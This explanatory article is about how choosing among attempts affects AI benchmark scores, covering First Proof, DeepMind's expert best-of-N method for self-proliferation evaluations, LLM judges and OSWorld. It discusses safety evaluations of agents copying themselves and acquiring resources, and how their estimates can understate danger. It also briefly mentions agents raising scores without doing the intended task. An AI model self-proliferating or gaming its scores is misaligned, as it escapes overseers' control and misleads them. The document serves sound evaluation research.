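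A later paper, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, gives some idea of how far software could replace the expert. It tested AI checking on 21 proofs, mostly from First Proof, that experts had already judged. When a model read each proof as a whole, it caught the errors in eight of the ten invalid ones. A stricter method, which made the model spell out every step, rejected all ten but also failed to accept three of the eleven valid proofs. One obstacle, on Problem 7, was that the model would not assume the groups in question are linear, which specialists take for granted. The sample is small and hand-picked, so these rates may not hold elsewhere.

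### How two agents became one score

DeepMind's two main agents, A and B, used different underlying models. The table shows the final expert assessments of their proofs, the proof DeepMind named as its first choice before the deadline, and OpenAI's claims as of 20 February. Neither company claimed Problems 1 or 3.

| Problem | OpenAI's claim | Aletheia A | Aletheia B | DeepMind's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
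| 2 | Withdrawn | Correct | Correct | A |
| 4 | Likely correct | No answer | No answer | None |
| 5 | Likely correct | Correct | Misread the question | A |
| 6 | Likely correct | No answer | No answer | None |
| 7 | No claim | Critically flawed | Correct | B |
| 8 | No claim | Inadequate | Correct (5 of 7 experts) | B |
| 9 | Likely correct | Correct | Correct | Variant of A |
| 10 | Likely correct | Correct | Correct | B |

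Agent A solved four problems and agent B solved five, an average of 4.5. Taking the better proof for each problem gives a score of six. The two agents returned twelve proofs and experts accepted nine, so a proof picked at random had a 25% chance of being a bad one. The headline score doesn't reflect this because rejected proofs don't lower it.

The difference between 4.5 and six overstates what human judgement contributed, because the team did not choose between A and B on every problem. DeepMind had started a third agent, a variant of A that used more computation to generate proofs, and stopped it after it had solved Problems 2 and 9. To keep to two candidates per problem, the team delayed running B on Problems 2, 5 and 9 until the last evening and did not read the results until after the deadline. The team had therefore read only A's correct proof for Problem 5 when it made its choice,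 and had not seen B's misreading.

On Problems 2, 9 and 10, both of the proofs available to the team were correct, and the choice affected the score only on Problems 7 and 8. Picking A's proof on both of those would have given a total score of four, and choosing at random would have given five on average. The team's actual choices gave six. Human selection therefore added about one problem compared with chance, in a test where the team had at most two candidates to choose from. It could add a good deal more with more candidates and a lower success rate per attempt.

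DeepMind seems to have chosen its proof for Problem 7 before learning that experts had accepted it. Fifty-two minutes before the deadline, the team e-mailed its solutions to the organisers with a table of its own provisional verdicts. It marked A's proof "Incorrect", meaning that it was confident of this, and B's proof "Incorrect?". B's proof had arrived late and the team had little expertise in the subject, so it guessed from experience with proofs of similar complexity that this one was wrong too. B's proof was still the team's first choice, and closer examination later showed that it was correct.

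The experts' final verdict therefore did not decide which proof counted. The team's provisional grading probably did, since the team was sure that A's proof was wrong and only suspected that B's was. This was ordinary selection by people with some relevant knowledge, and it happened to work. By the team's verdicts that night, DeepMind had solved five problems. Feng and colleagues write that the best-of-two results in the e-mailed table agree with the final ones. That is true of the proofs chosen but not of the verdict on Problem 7.

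The e-mailed table also shows that quick expert judgement can be unreliable. Before the deadline, all three experts thought A's proof of Problem 8 was correct. After a closer look, one of them found gaps in important places and another thought it fell a bit short, so DeepMind downgraded it to "Inadequate". On Problem 10, the team recorded A's correct proof as incorrect because of a misunderstanding between an expert and the lead author. Including Problem 7, the team's provisional verdicts were wrong on three of the nine proofs by A and B that it had read. Anyone at OpenAI choosing between proofs in a hurry would have faced similar risks.

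### The dispute over Problem 8

Problem 8 is to determine whether a certain kind of surface made of flat pieces can always be smoothed while preserving the geometric property of being Lagrangian. B's proof smooths the surface near each corner, then extends the smoothing along the edges. DeepMind asked four specialists in symplectic geometry, the relevant field, and three mathematicians from neighbouring fields to review the proof. One from each group judged it incomplete, and the other five accepted it.

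The objection was that the extension along the edges needed more detail. None of the seven reported an error, but most found parts of the last two steps vague and thought the proof needed revision before publication, so their disagreement was about what counted as a minor revision.

The organisers' tests give some reason to side with the doubters. The two best proofs that Abouzaid saw from public models also smoothed the corners and then tried to join the pieces, and both made errors where the treatment of the corners met that of the edges. He said the errors could be repaired, though only with significant computation. B's proof may avoid them, but it gives the least detail on the same difficulty, so the five-to-two majority for accepting it is weaker support than it would be for a routine step. If Problem 8 doesn't count, DeepMind's score falls from six to five, and each agent's individual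 score is four.

### Five and six

OpenAI's score of five and DeepMind's six don't show that human selection adds little, even though OpenAI relied on it more and scored lower. The scores come from different models, and OpenAI's was still changing during the test. DeepMind's Aletheia also surrounds its model with a checker and uses a lot of computation on each problem. On Problem 7, it used about ten times as much as the team had ever seen before. OpenAI's post gives no figure for computation. OpenAI also used hints and requests for clarification, which DeepMind did not, so even if the systems were otherwise identical, a difference in scores would combine the effects of selection and help.

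DeepMind and OpenAI also used different scoring standards. DeepMind counted a proof if most of its experts thought it publishable after minor revisions, and some of those experts had ties to Google. OpenAI counted proofs it believed had "a high chance of being correct". With only ten problems, a difference of one problem would mean little even if everything else matched.

The two companies also claimed to have solved largely different problems. Both claimed problems 5, 9 and 10, while only OpenAI claimed 4 and 6 and only DeepMind claimed 2, 7 and 8. Neither of DeepMind's Aletheia agents returned an answer to 4 or 6, so DeepMind could not have added those problems by choosing better. This pattern suggests that the systems had different strengths or different luck, but it doesn't show how much either company's choices helped.

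Measuring the effect of selection requires comparing the proofs a company's staff chose with the average of all the attempts they chose from, using the same model and graders. DeepMind's paper comes close to allowing this comparison because it includes both agents' outputs and a verdict on each, so the gain of about one problem can be calculated. OpenAI's post includes only the chosen proofs, so its total of five could include a large gain from selection or none.

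OpenAI said that its process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation", and that it hoped to discuss a more rigorous experiment with the organisers. This candour is useful because without it nobody outside the company would know that people had chosen among attempts. But readers can't tell from the warning whether the score is too high or too low, or by how much, and those who see only "five out of ten" will miss the warning.

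The organisers' published reactions date from 14 February, six days before OpenAI described its procedure in detail, so they concern human involvement in general. Abouzaid told Howlett that the team had not expected AI companies to "put this much labor into it". Howlett reported that several submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked, although the guidance ruled out mathematical input from people. Abouzaid called the round an experiment meant to get feedback. The organisers were already planning a second round with tighter controls, in which they would run and grade the systems themselves.

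## A person chooses at every step: the expert best-of-N method

The people who picked solutions for First Proof at OpenAI and DeepMind chose among finished proofs. A person can also choose while an agent is still working, by selecting its next action from several proposals at every step. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) and called it expert best-of-N. They used it to estimate how likely an agent was to complete a dangerous task on its own when it almost never succeeded, rather than to get a better score. Their evidence was how much choosing the agent needed.

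### Estimating a success rate too small to observe

One group of tasks tested self-proliferation, an agent's ability to set up copies of itself on other machines and acquire the resources to keep them running. The tasks included installing a Bitcoin wallet and setting up an open-source language model on a cloud server. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, agents built on those models were not close to succeeding on most of them.

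Repeated failures leave the success rate very uncertain. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten runs in a row, and an agent that succeeds once in a million runs will almost certainly fail all ten too. If the true rate is one in 100,000, evaluators need 100,000 runs on average to see one success, and a single run can take hours.

The DeepMind team therefore had four methods and moved on to the next when one gave no estimate. They started with end-to-end runs, in which the agent tries the whole task several times and the evaluators count the successes.

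If there were none, they divided the task into milestones for the agent to pass in order. They started the agent several times at each milestone, as if it had already passed the earlier ones, and multiplied the success rates. Suppose a task has two halves and the agent passes each with probability 1/20, so it completes the task once in 400 runs on average. In 100 full runs, about 95 end in the first half and provide no information about the second. Running each half 100 times takes about as much compute, and the variance of the estimate is nearly ten times lower.

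According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of the four milestones of the task "Implement paper". From these results, the DeepMind team calculated an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one attempt. Any agent that failed all forty runs would get the same bound, whether it nearly succeeded each time or never made a sensible move. The team used expert best-of-N on the milestones that an agent could not pass, to tell such agents apart.

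As a last resort, the evaluators used a "golden solution", a complete solution written by a person. They calculated, token by token, the probability that the model would produce exactly those actions. This method always gives an estimate, but the estimate can be many orders of magnitude below the true success rate because it covers only one of the many ways to complete a task.

### One step and its cost in bits

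At each step of an expert best-of-N run, the evaluators sample N possible actions from the model, remove duplicates, and sort the rest by the probability the model assigns them. The expert reads down the list and picks the first action they expect to make progress, without writing anything or giving hints. The agent carries out that action and receives the result, and then the evaluators sample a new set of actions.

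If the expert takes the action in position i, the evaluators count that choice as log2(i(i+1)) bits of help to the agent. The first action counts as 1 bit, the second as 2.6, the third as 3.6 and the tenth as 6.8.

The formula comes from information theory, in which identifying an outcome of probability p takes −log2(p) bits. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/4 takes two. The method assumes the expert will take the action in position i with probability 1/(i(i+1)), which is 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These probabilities add up to 1 over an infinite list, because each equals 1/i − 1/(i+1) and every term except the initial 1 cancels. They shrink slowly, so the tenth action doesn't take many more bits than the fifth.

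Suppose an agent needs four steps to finish a task, and the expert takes the actions in positions 1, 1, 3 and 2. The cost is 1 + 1 + 3.6 + 2.6, or about 8.2 bits. To turn bits back into a probability, the evaluators raise 2 to the power of minus the number of bits. The same result comes from multiplying the assumed probabilities of the four choices:

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/288

The method would therefore estimate that the agent completes this task alone about once in 288 runs.

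### Choosing at every step and choosing once

One choice among n finished attempts conveys at most log2(n) bits. When DeepMind's team chose between two Aletheia proofs of a First Proof problem, they contributed at most one bit to the answer. An expert who chooses from ten actions at each of 50 steps can contribute up to 166 bits. (The charge for a step can be higher than this maximum, because the formula assumes that experts usually take an action near the top of the list.)

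Choosing at every step also produces a success far more often than choosing among finished attempts. Suppose a task has ten steps, the agent gets each one right with probability 0.5, and one wrong step ruins the run. The agent alone completes the task once in 1,024 runs on average. If it makes ten attempts and a perfect selector picks the best, the success rate is about 1%. If a perfect selector instead picks from ten proposed actions at each step, the success rate is about 99%. Both procedures use at most 100 sampled actions. Stepwise choice does better because it keeps the agent's progress, whereas a finished attempt with a good first half is still lost if the second half goes wrong.

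Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues found the same effect when they used the forty failures on "Implement paper" to calculate how many tries an agent could have before its risk of completing the task might exceed 1%. They counted each try at a milestone separately. The limit is 185 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only ten if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed. Both figures assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in real use than it was in the test.

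With enough choices, a person can supply the whole solution. Someone who repeatedly picks one letter from a list of 26 is typing, even though the machine proposed every letter. An expert choosing among whole actions has far less control, because actions are much larger units and the model has to generate them. Over hundreds of steps, though, the expert can still steer a run into situations the agent would hardly ever reach alone. This is useful for finding out what the agent would do in those situations, but it also means that a completed run shows only that the agent can propose the right actions, not that it can choose them.

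### Checking the estimates against real success rates

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested these methods on tasks that agents could complete often enough to measure the true success rate. They did the study through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, under the supervision of Marius Hobbhahn and Jérémy Scheurer of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The researchers used ten tasks, such as debugging a program or following a trail of puzzles through a set of folders, and gave each one to GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. They ran every task 100 times from start to finish and every milestone 100 times. Expert best-of-N takes much more work, so they did only three runs per task, with 16 proposals at each step.

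The researchers first counted a full run as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in the right order. Under this rule, the milestone estimates fitted well, and the true rate was outside the 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. In that task, the agent had to modify a program, run it and modify it again. It succeeded in 1% of full runs, but the milestone estimate was 0.1%. Only seven of 100 runs had passed the first milestone, all with poor work, and the researchers started the second milestone from those seven. When they started it from a solution written by a person instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%, above the true rate.

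In practice, evaluators care whether an agent reaches the goal, not which route it takes. When the researchers judged full runs only by the final answer, the milestone method underestimated the success rate, and seven of the ten true rates were outside its intervals. Agents sometimes skipped a milestone or guessed its answer. In one task, the researchers expected a calculation in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. DeepMind's own tasks had similar problems. In one, the agent was supposed to sign up for an online service before installing software, although either order would have worked.

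The table compares the estimates with the success rates based on final answers. Its last column shows the Expert Completion Ratio, which the researchers also tried as a replacement for expert best-of-N.

| Task | Actual rate | Milestones | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double then double | 96% | 95% | 0.4% | 98% |
| Food sales | 95% | 77% | 5.5% | 70% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 56% | 0.2% | 24% |
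| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 39% | 0.4% | 37% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 67% | 13.8% | 65% |
| Secret santa | 48% | 32% | 1.7% | 36% |
| Debugging program | 40% | 36% | 5.0% | 30% |
| Fibonacci square | 29% | 25% | 1.7% | 37% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 18% | Below 0.1% | 8% |
| Agent script | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Average error, in points | | 14 | 55 | 20 |

Expert best-of-N underestimated the actual rate on every task, usually by a lot, and its estimates had little relation to task difficulty. The estimates were too low even though the researchers left failed expert runs out of the averages, which should have raised them. They excluded these runs because a failed run would count as infinitely many bits.

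"Double then double" shows the problem most clearly. The agent submits the number 1, then keeps doubling it and submitting the result, through eight milestones. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the method estimated 0.4%. The formula gives this figure if the expert takes the first action all eight times, since (1/2)^8 is 1/256. The method therefore counted eight bits of help, although the agent seems to have needed none.

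Underestimating an agent is especially bad in a safety test, because the evaluators could conclude that it is harmless when it would succeed most of the time.

### Why bits of help do not convert into a success rate

Højmark and colleagues trace the error to the way the method corrects for the expert's influence. In importance sampling, statisticians study rare events by making them happen more often and then giving each one less weight. The correct weight is the event's probability under normal conditions divided by its probability under the altered ones. If nearly every action the model proposes would make progress, the expert changes almost nothing and the weight should be close to 1, but the method never uses a weight above 1/2.

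A simple model shows how the error depends on the difficulty of a step. Suppose each proposal is useful with probability s, whatever its position in an unlimited list. The correct weight is then s, the chance that the agent would have taken a useful action by itself. The expert takes the action in position i with probability s(1 − s)^(i−1), and the method gives that choice a weight of 1/(i(i+1)).

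| Chance that a proposal is useful | Correct weight | Average weight in the method |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.083 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.0096 |

In this model, the method is nearly accurate for hard steps but off by a factor of two for trivial ones. The difference matters because Højmark and colleagues tested the method on tasks that agents completed fairly often, while DeepMind designed it for tasks that agents almost never complete. But a long task can contain one hard step and 50 easy ones, such as opening files and running commands. The easy steps alone would add at least 50 bits, making the estimate too low by a factor of about a quadrillion.

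Removing duplicates can cause an error in the other direction. If a model proposes the same wrong command 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time, the expert will usually see a list of two, with the right command second. The method then uses a weight of 1/6, when the correct weight is 1/10.

No formula for converting bits into a success rate could correct for the bits that trivial steps add. Suppose an easy task scores 5 bits and a hard one scores 25. Evaluators could add 20 trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to the end of the easy task without much changing the agent's success rate. Both tasks would then score 25 bits, although the agent would still complete the easy one far more often.

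The assumed probabilities are also somewhat arbitrary. If the method used 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, position i would add i bits. The earlier example would then total 7 bits instead of 8.2, and the estimate would be 1 in 128 instead of 1 in 288. Another set of probabilities could assign fewer bits to the first action, but it would have to assign more to some of the others, since the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Højmark and colleagues think a different choice might reduce the problem slightly but would not solve it.

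The result also depends on the expert. One expert might accept the first action on the list, while a more cautious one takes the third, which requires 2.6 more bits and lowers the estimate by a factor of six. If this happened at ten steps, their estimates would differ by a factor of about 60 million. The method also gives a single number with no confidence interval, so a reader can't see how uncertain it is.

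### Counting the useful actions instead

With the Expert Completion Ratio, the expert also counts how many of the proposed actions would make progress before choosing the best one for the agent to carry out. Duplicates stay in the list because an action that the model proposes often is one it would probably take by itself. If 10 of 10 proposals are useful at the first step, 5 of 10 at the second and 8 of 10 at the third, the estimated success rate is roughly 1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. Easy steps, where nearly every proposal is useful, barely lower the estimate.

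The ratio's estimates had an average error of 20 points, compared with 55 for expert best-of-N. They were still worse than the milestone estimates, and on "Freon volume" the ratio gave 24% when the agent succeeded 91% of the time. The average error was only 8 points when the ratio was compared with the stricter success rates, which required the agent to pass every milestone in order. The expert may have counted mainly the actions that followed the expected route, in which case the ratio would have the same weakness as milestones.

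The ratio depends on two assumptions that cause errors in opposite directions. The first is that an agent never recovers from an unhelpful action. Agents often do recover, so this makes the estimate too low, and the error will grow as agents get better at correcting their mistakes. The second is that the later steps are equally hard after any of the useful actions. But the expert always continues from the best one, which probably makes the later steps look easier than they would be for the agent alone.

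The results are only a first indication because they rest on three expert runs per task. The researchers left the ratio out of their paper and recommended methods that physicists and chemists use to study rare events. In one of these, weighted ensemble sampling, a program runs many copies of a process and duplicates those that get furthest. It divides each copy's weight among its duplicates, so it can explore promising runs more without distorting the final estimate. Applying this to agents would require a reliable measure of a run's progress, and the researchers didn't test one.

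### Bits as a measure of help

A bit count may be useful even if it can't be converted into a success rate. In the July talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong (2024) described the count as the "number of bits of assistance" that an AI needs, combining the results of milestones, human choice and golden solutions. She hoped it would change more gradually than the pass-or-fail result of an ordinary benchmark, so that DeepMind could plot it from model to model and predict when an agent would pass.

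For this purpose, the number of bits has to fall as models improve, but it doesn't have to match a probability. If the tasks and the expert stay the same, the bits counted for trivial steps affect every model's total in a similar way, so part of the error cancels out in a comparison.

Google published a comparison of this kind in *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), its report on a family of openly available models. The comparison covers ten self-proliferation tasks with 45 milestones.

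| Model | Tasks completed | Milestones passed | Expert bits for all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 | 16 | 13,026 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 | 22 | 12,462 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 11,046 |

The three models completed the same number of tasks, but their bit counts differ and rank them in the same order as the number of milestones they passed. This only weakly supports the method, because the milestone results are part of the bit count.

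These totals would be absurd if converted into probabilities. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, would have about a 1 in 10^3325 chance of completing all ten tasks. The size of the totals also suggests that much of the count comes from golden solutions. Gemini 1.5 Pro needed about 1,100 bits per task, and an expert who picks from 16 actions can add at most 8.1 bits per step. Reaching 1,100 bits through choices alone would take well over 100 steps, whereas a golden solution can add several bits for every unlikely token.

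Combining the methods may also make the count less gradual than Phuong hoped. If an agent passes a milestone in one run out of ten, that milestone adds about 3 bits. If it fails all ten, the evaluators use expert choice, and a milestone with 30 steps adds at least 30 bits. The total could therefore fall suddenly when an agent first passes a milestone, even if it has improved only slightly. It is also hard to know how low the count has to be before an agent can do a task alone, because expert choice adds one bit per step even when the agent needs no help.

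It is unclear whether any developer still used expert bits in 2025 or 2026. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents and their safety testing, lists Google's tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For cybersecurity, Google still used an internal set of tasks from the 2024 DeepMind paper. For autonomy, the index lists RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and does not mention expert bits. A developer might drop the method because an expert has to read several proposals at every step of every run. Milestones need much less human work, and researchers, including Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues in 2026, are still developing that part of DeepMind's approach.

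## The system chooses among its own attempts

A model can replace the expert in a method like expert best-of-N. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a model assessed the proposed actions at each step of an agent's run. With nine proposals per step instead of one, the agent's success rate rose from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, which simulates customer service, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. No person took part in the choices, so the higher scores still measure autonomous performance.

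### How best-of-n can be autonomous

A harness can choose among finished attempts in the same way. Suppose it makes ten attempts at a problem and picks one to return, without human input or access to hidden answers. Because the user asks once and gets one answer, the whole procedure is a single attempt by a larger system that uses more compute. That system's pass@1 is the share of problems for which it returns a correct answer.

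Evaluators can still add human selection if they run the ten-attempt harness three times and publish the answer they like best, because the score then depends partly on their choice. A harness that can try its ten answers on the benchmark's grader also isn't a fair model of what users get, because its score is pass@10.

*LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) divides the work into generation, which determines the available answers, and verification, which determines the one that the user receives. Since a random choice gives the single-attempt score on average and a perfect selector gives pass@k, the quality of a selector is easiest to see from how far it moves the score from one to the other:

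share of gain captured = (selected score − single-attempt score) / (perfect-selector score − single-attempt score)

A random choice captures 0% and a perfect selector captures 100%. A selector that picks wrong answers more often than a random choice would captures a negative share. The selector in the earlier example, which approved 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones, captured about 60% with five attempts.

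### What the selector goes by

*Majority vote*, also called self-consistency, uses only the final answers. The harness counts how often each answer appears and returns the most common one. This works well when wrong answers differ from one another. If a model is right 40% of the time and never makes the same mistake twice, a vote over nine attempts is right about 94% of the time. If all its wrong attempts give the same answer, the vote is right only 27% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. Voting requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers. A sound proof and a flawed proof of the same theorem end with the same statement, so a vote can't distinguish them.

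For computer programs, the harness can run *tests* and discard the attempts that fail. Tests show how a program behaves only on the inputs they cover, which is why the wrong programs in Stroebl and colleagues' study passed. If the agent writes its own tests and the model has misread the task, the program and the tests may contain the same misreading, and a correct program could then fail while a wrong one passes.

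A *trained scorer*, or reward model, learns from many earlier answers with known verdicts or ratings, then gives each new answer a score. It is least reliable on problems unlike those it learned from. The harness returns the attempt with the highest score, which may be good or just overrated. Making more attempts adds to this problem because it raises the chance that at least one is badly overrated.

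A general-purpose model can also act as a *judge*, reading the attempts and applying any relevant knowledge it has. It can score them one at a time, approve or reject each, or compare them. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a knockout tournament in which the judge compares two attempts at a time, one aspect after another. Users can add an aspect to reflect their own taste, which in one test made the tournament favour shorter solutions to mathematics problems.

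A judge may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the attempts. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a model that scored its own attempts from 0 to 10 captured almost none of the possible gain on any benchmark, and sometimes a negative share. A jury of different models captured all of it on AIME 2024, although that competition has only 30 problems. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as checkers and also found that checking works best when the checker and the solver come from different model families. The benefit shrank as the two models became more alike.

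Other results show that model judges can be useful. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, choosing among finished attempts raised scores by 18.5 percentage points on AIME and 21.3 points on HMMT, both mathematics competitions, and by 9.5 points on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks. The failure in *LLMs as a Jury* may have come partly from scoring the attempts separately, and the paper acknowledges that a more elaborate judge could do better.

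### When the system can read its own score

Some tasks need no judge because the system can measure its own success. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, used such tasks in its 2024 benchmark RE-Bench. In one, the agent has to make a program for a graphics chip run faster, and it can time the program at any point. On most of the tasks, agents could run the scoring program while they worked. METR then reported the highest score from several runs, and did the same for repeated attempts by human experts.

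A few lines of code could pick the highest score for a user, so a best-of-k result on such a task fairly describes an autonomous system with enough computing for k runs.

The highest score can still overstate performance if the measurement is noisy. If ten programs are equally fast and each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 2%, the largest of the ten errors will average about 1.5 standard deviations, so the winner will look about 3% faster than it is. Timing the winner again removes this bias. Repeating the measurement won't help if an agent has found a way to raise the score without doing what the task's designers wanted, because the same method will raise the score again.

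In most benchmarks the system can't see its score. A referee or a hidden script checks the answer, and the selector has to predict the result.

### Ten attempts at a desktop task

OSWorld is a benchmark of this second kind. Its tasks are everyday ones on a Linux desktop, such as hiding certain rows in a spreadsheet, and human-written scripts check the results. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used it to test a method called Behavior Best-of-N.

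Their harness runs the agent ten times from the same starting state. A model compares the screenshots before and after each action and describes what changed. A judge then compares the ten descriptions in a single multiple-choice question and picks one. With GPT-5 in all three roles and up to 100 steps per run, the agent solved 62.6% of 361 tasks in a single attempt and 69.9% when the judge chose among ten.

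The perfect-selector score for ten attempts can be calculated from the judge's accuracy. On the 159 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, the judge picked a successful one 78.4% of the time. For the overall score to be 69.9%, the agent must have solved about 128 other tasks in all ten attempts and about 74 in none. A perfect selector would therefore have scored about 79%, and the judge captured a little over 40% of the possible gain over a single attempt. The judge's 78.4% accuracy is less impressive given that a random choice would have been right on about 62% of the same tasks, if the ten runs averaged the reported single-attempt score.

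A revised version of the paper, from February 2026, adds tests with four attempts per task.

| Models making the four attempts | Perfect selector | Judge's choice | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.7% | 66.5% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 69.9% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 74.3% | 67.7% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two each | 79.1% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| Those three and GPT-5 Mini, one each | 80.5% | 68.4% | 12.1 |

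A perfect selector would have scored highest when choosing among attempts from all four models, but the judge did better with attempts from only the two strongest. More varied attempts raise the best possible score, but they can also give the judge more bad attempts to choose from.

With attempts by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the revised version's best result was 72.6%, just above the 72.36% that people scored on OSWorld. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several newer models, so 72.6% is a poor guide to how today's best agents would do on the benchmark, and the gap between the judge and a perfect selector is the more lasting finding.

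Some of that gap comes from the scripts, which accept only one predefined solution. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues inspected the 35 tasks on which the judge had apparently chosen wrongly and decided that most of its choices were acceptable. Counting those choices as correct raised the judge's accuracy to 92.8% and the overall score to 76.3%. But they rechecked only the judge's apparent mistakes. A similar review of single attempts would have raised the 62.6% too, so the gain from selection isn't the difference between 76.3% and 62.6%.

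The 12 remaining mistakes had two causes. In eight cases the written description was wrong, for example by omitting the minus sign in front of a colour setting. In the other four, one part of the agent had finished the job with code, but another part did not detect this, redid it by hand and spoiled the result. The judge chose these runs because their descriptions contained more activity.

The results also depended on how the judge evaluated the attempts. With ten attempts by GPT-5 Mini, the judge scored 60.2% when it was given descriptions of changes and 56.0% when it was given only screenshots. A judge that rated each attempt separately from 1 to 5 did little better than random choice, and its results fell as the number of attempts approached ten.

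No person chose among the attempts, but people wrote the judge's instructions, which include rules such as keeping a spreadsheet's layout and closing Chrome's settings tab so that changes take effect. These rules would help a human assistant too, but they look well suited to OSWorld's tasks and scripts. The run is autonomous by the usual definition, though part of the judge's skill may come from people who knew what the benchmark rewards. Testing the system on tasks its designers had never seen would show how much. With three attempts, the method did raise scores on two other benchmarks, from 50.2% to 56.6% on Windows tasks and from 68.1% to 71.6% on Android tasks.

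Selecting among attempts is also expensive. One run cost $0.72 per task on average, so ten cost about $7.20 before any judging. The harness must also be able to discard the other nine attempts, which is easy when each runs on a copied virtual machine but much harder when the agent has sent an e-mail or bought something each time.

### Judges that agree with the answer key and still choose badly

Developers often check a judge by comparing its scores with reference scores over a large set of answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows why this can mislead. If every answer to an easy question is good and every answer to a hard one is bad, a judge that only recognises easy questions will agree closely with the reference scores. But it can't tell two answers to the same question apart, and best-of-n depends entirely on that ability.

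Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and used four answers to each from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer separately from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, a level many developers would accept. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and achieved 21% of the possible gain.

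One reason was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. Two answers to the same prompt got identical scores in about two thirds of comparisons, and the harness then chose at random. In a second test, Landesberg showed GPT-5 two answers at once and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the gain captured rose from 21% to 61%. Some pairs contained a deliberately bad answer, which made both shares higher than for answers of similar quality.

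These results fit those from OSWorld and *LLMs as a Jury*, in which judges that scored each attempt separately also chose poorly. However, when Landesberg had judges compare every pair among four answers and accounted for the computing used, comparison did worse than separate scoring.

The choice of judge made a larger difference. On a sample of 500 prompts, Llama 3.3 70B captured 19% of the gain, Claude Sonnet 4 captured 48% and GPT-5.2 captured 69%. Landesberg took the dataset's reference scores as given, so a judge could do well by favoring the qualities that scored highly, whether or not people prefer them.

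Most best-of-n harnesses choose among attempts by one model, which tend to be more alike than answers from several. Landesberg tested this kind of selection in a pilot with 24 prompts, using GPT-5.2's verdicts as the reference. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the reference over all the answers, but the judge captured only 2% of the possible gain. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but it suggests that testing a selector on easily distinguished answers can make it look better than it will be in use. The same effect appears in Landesberg's main data, where adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt raised the share captured from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the other four.

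### Models that check proofs

Unlike a chatbot's answer, a proof is either sound or not, but finding a flaw can take an expert days. Skill at solving problems doesn't guarantee skill at checking solutions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which Gemini Deep Think was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs, though it reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad.

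Barkallah and colleagues, who include the First Proof organiser Mohammed Abouzaid, had a model rewrite each proof as small modules, each with its assumptions, conclusion and reasoning written out. The model then checked the modules one by one. This keeps each check short and exposes places where a later step relies on more than an earlier one established. In one olympiad proof, an early step showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as meaning that all the numbers in the set had the same sign, and the module-by-module check found the error.

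To test the method on research mathematics, they used AI proofs from First Proof's second round. They left out one system whose proofs each had many errors, and kept only the proofs on which all the referees agreed. This left three correct proofs and 13 flawed ones, which contained 24 separate errors. GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors in one pass when it checked module by module, compared with 54% when it read each proof as a whole. With either method, about a quarter of its objections matched no error the referees had reported. Repeating the check raised the share of errors found to 71% for module-by-module checking, but barely changed it for whole-proof reading.

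With either method, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps in olympiad-level proofs when it checked each proof eight times. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, eight checks still missed about 40% of the known errors. Models therefore seem to be worst at choosing among attempts in research mathematics, where there are also the fewest experts who could choose instead.

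These rates can't be converted into a success rate for choosing proofs. A selector doesn't have to find every error, because one fatal error is enough to reject a proof. It must also avoid rejecting correct proofs, but the test included only three, too few to measure how often it would wrongly reject one. The test also excludes the proofs on which referees disagreed, which are probably the hardest to choose between.

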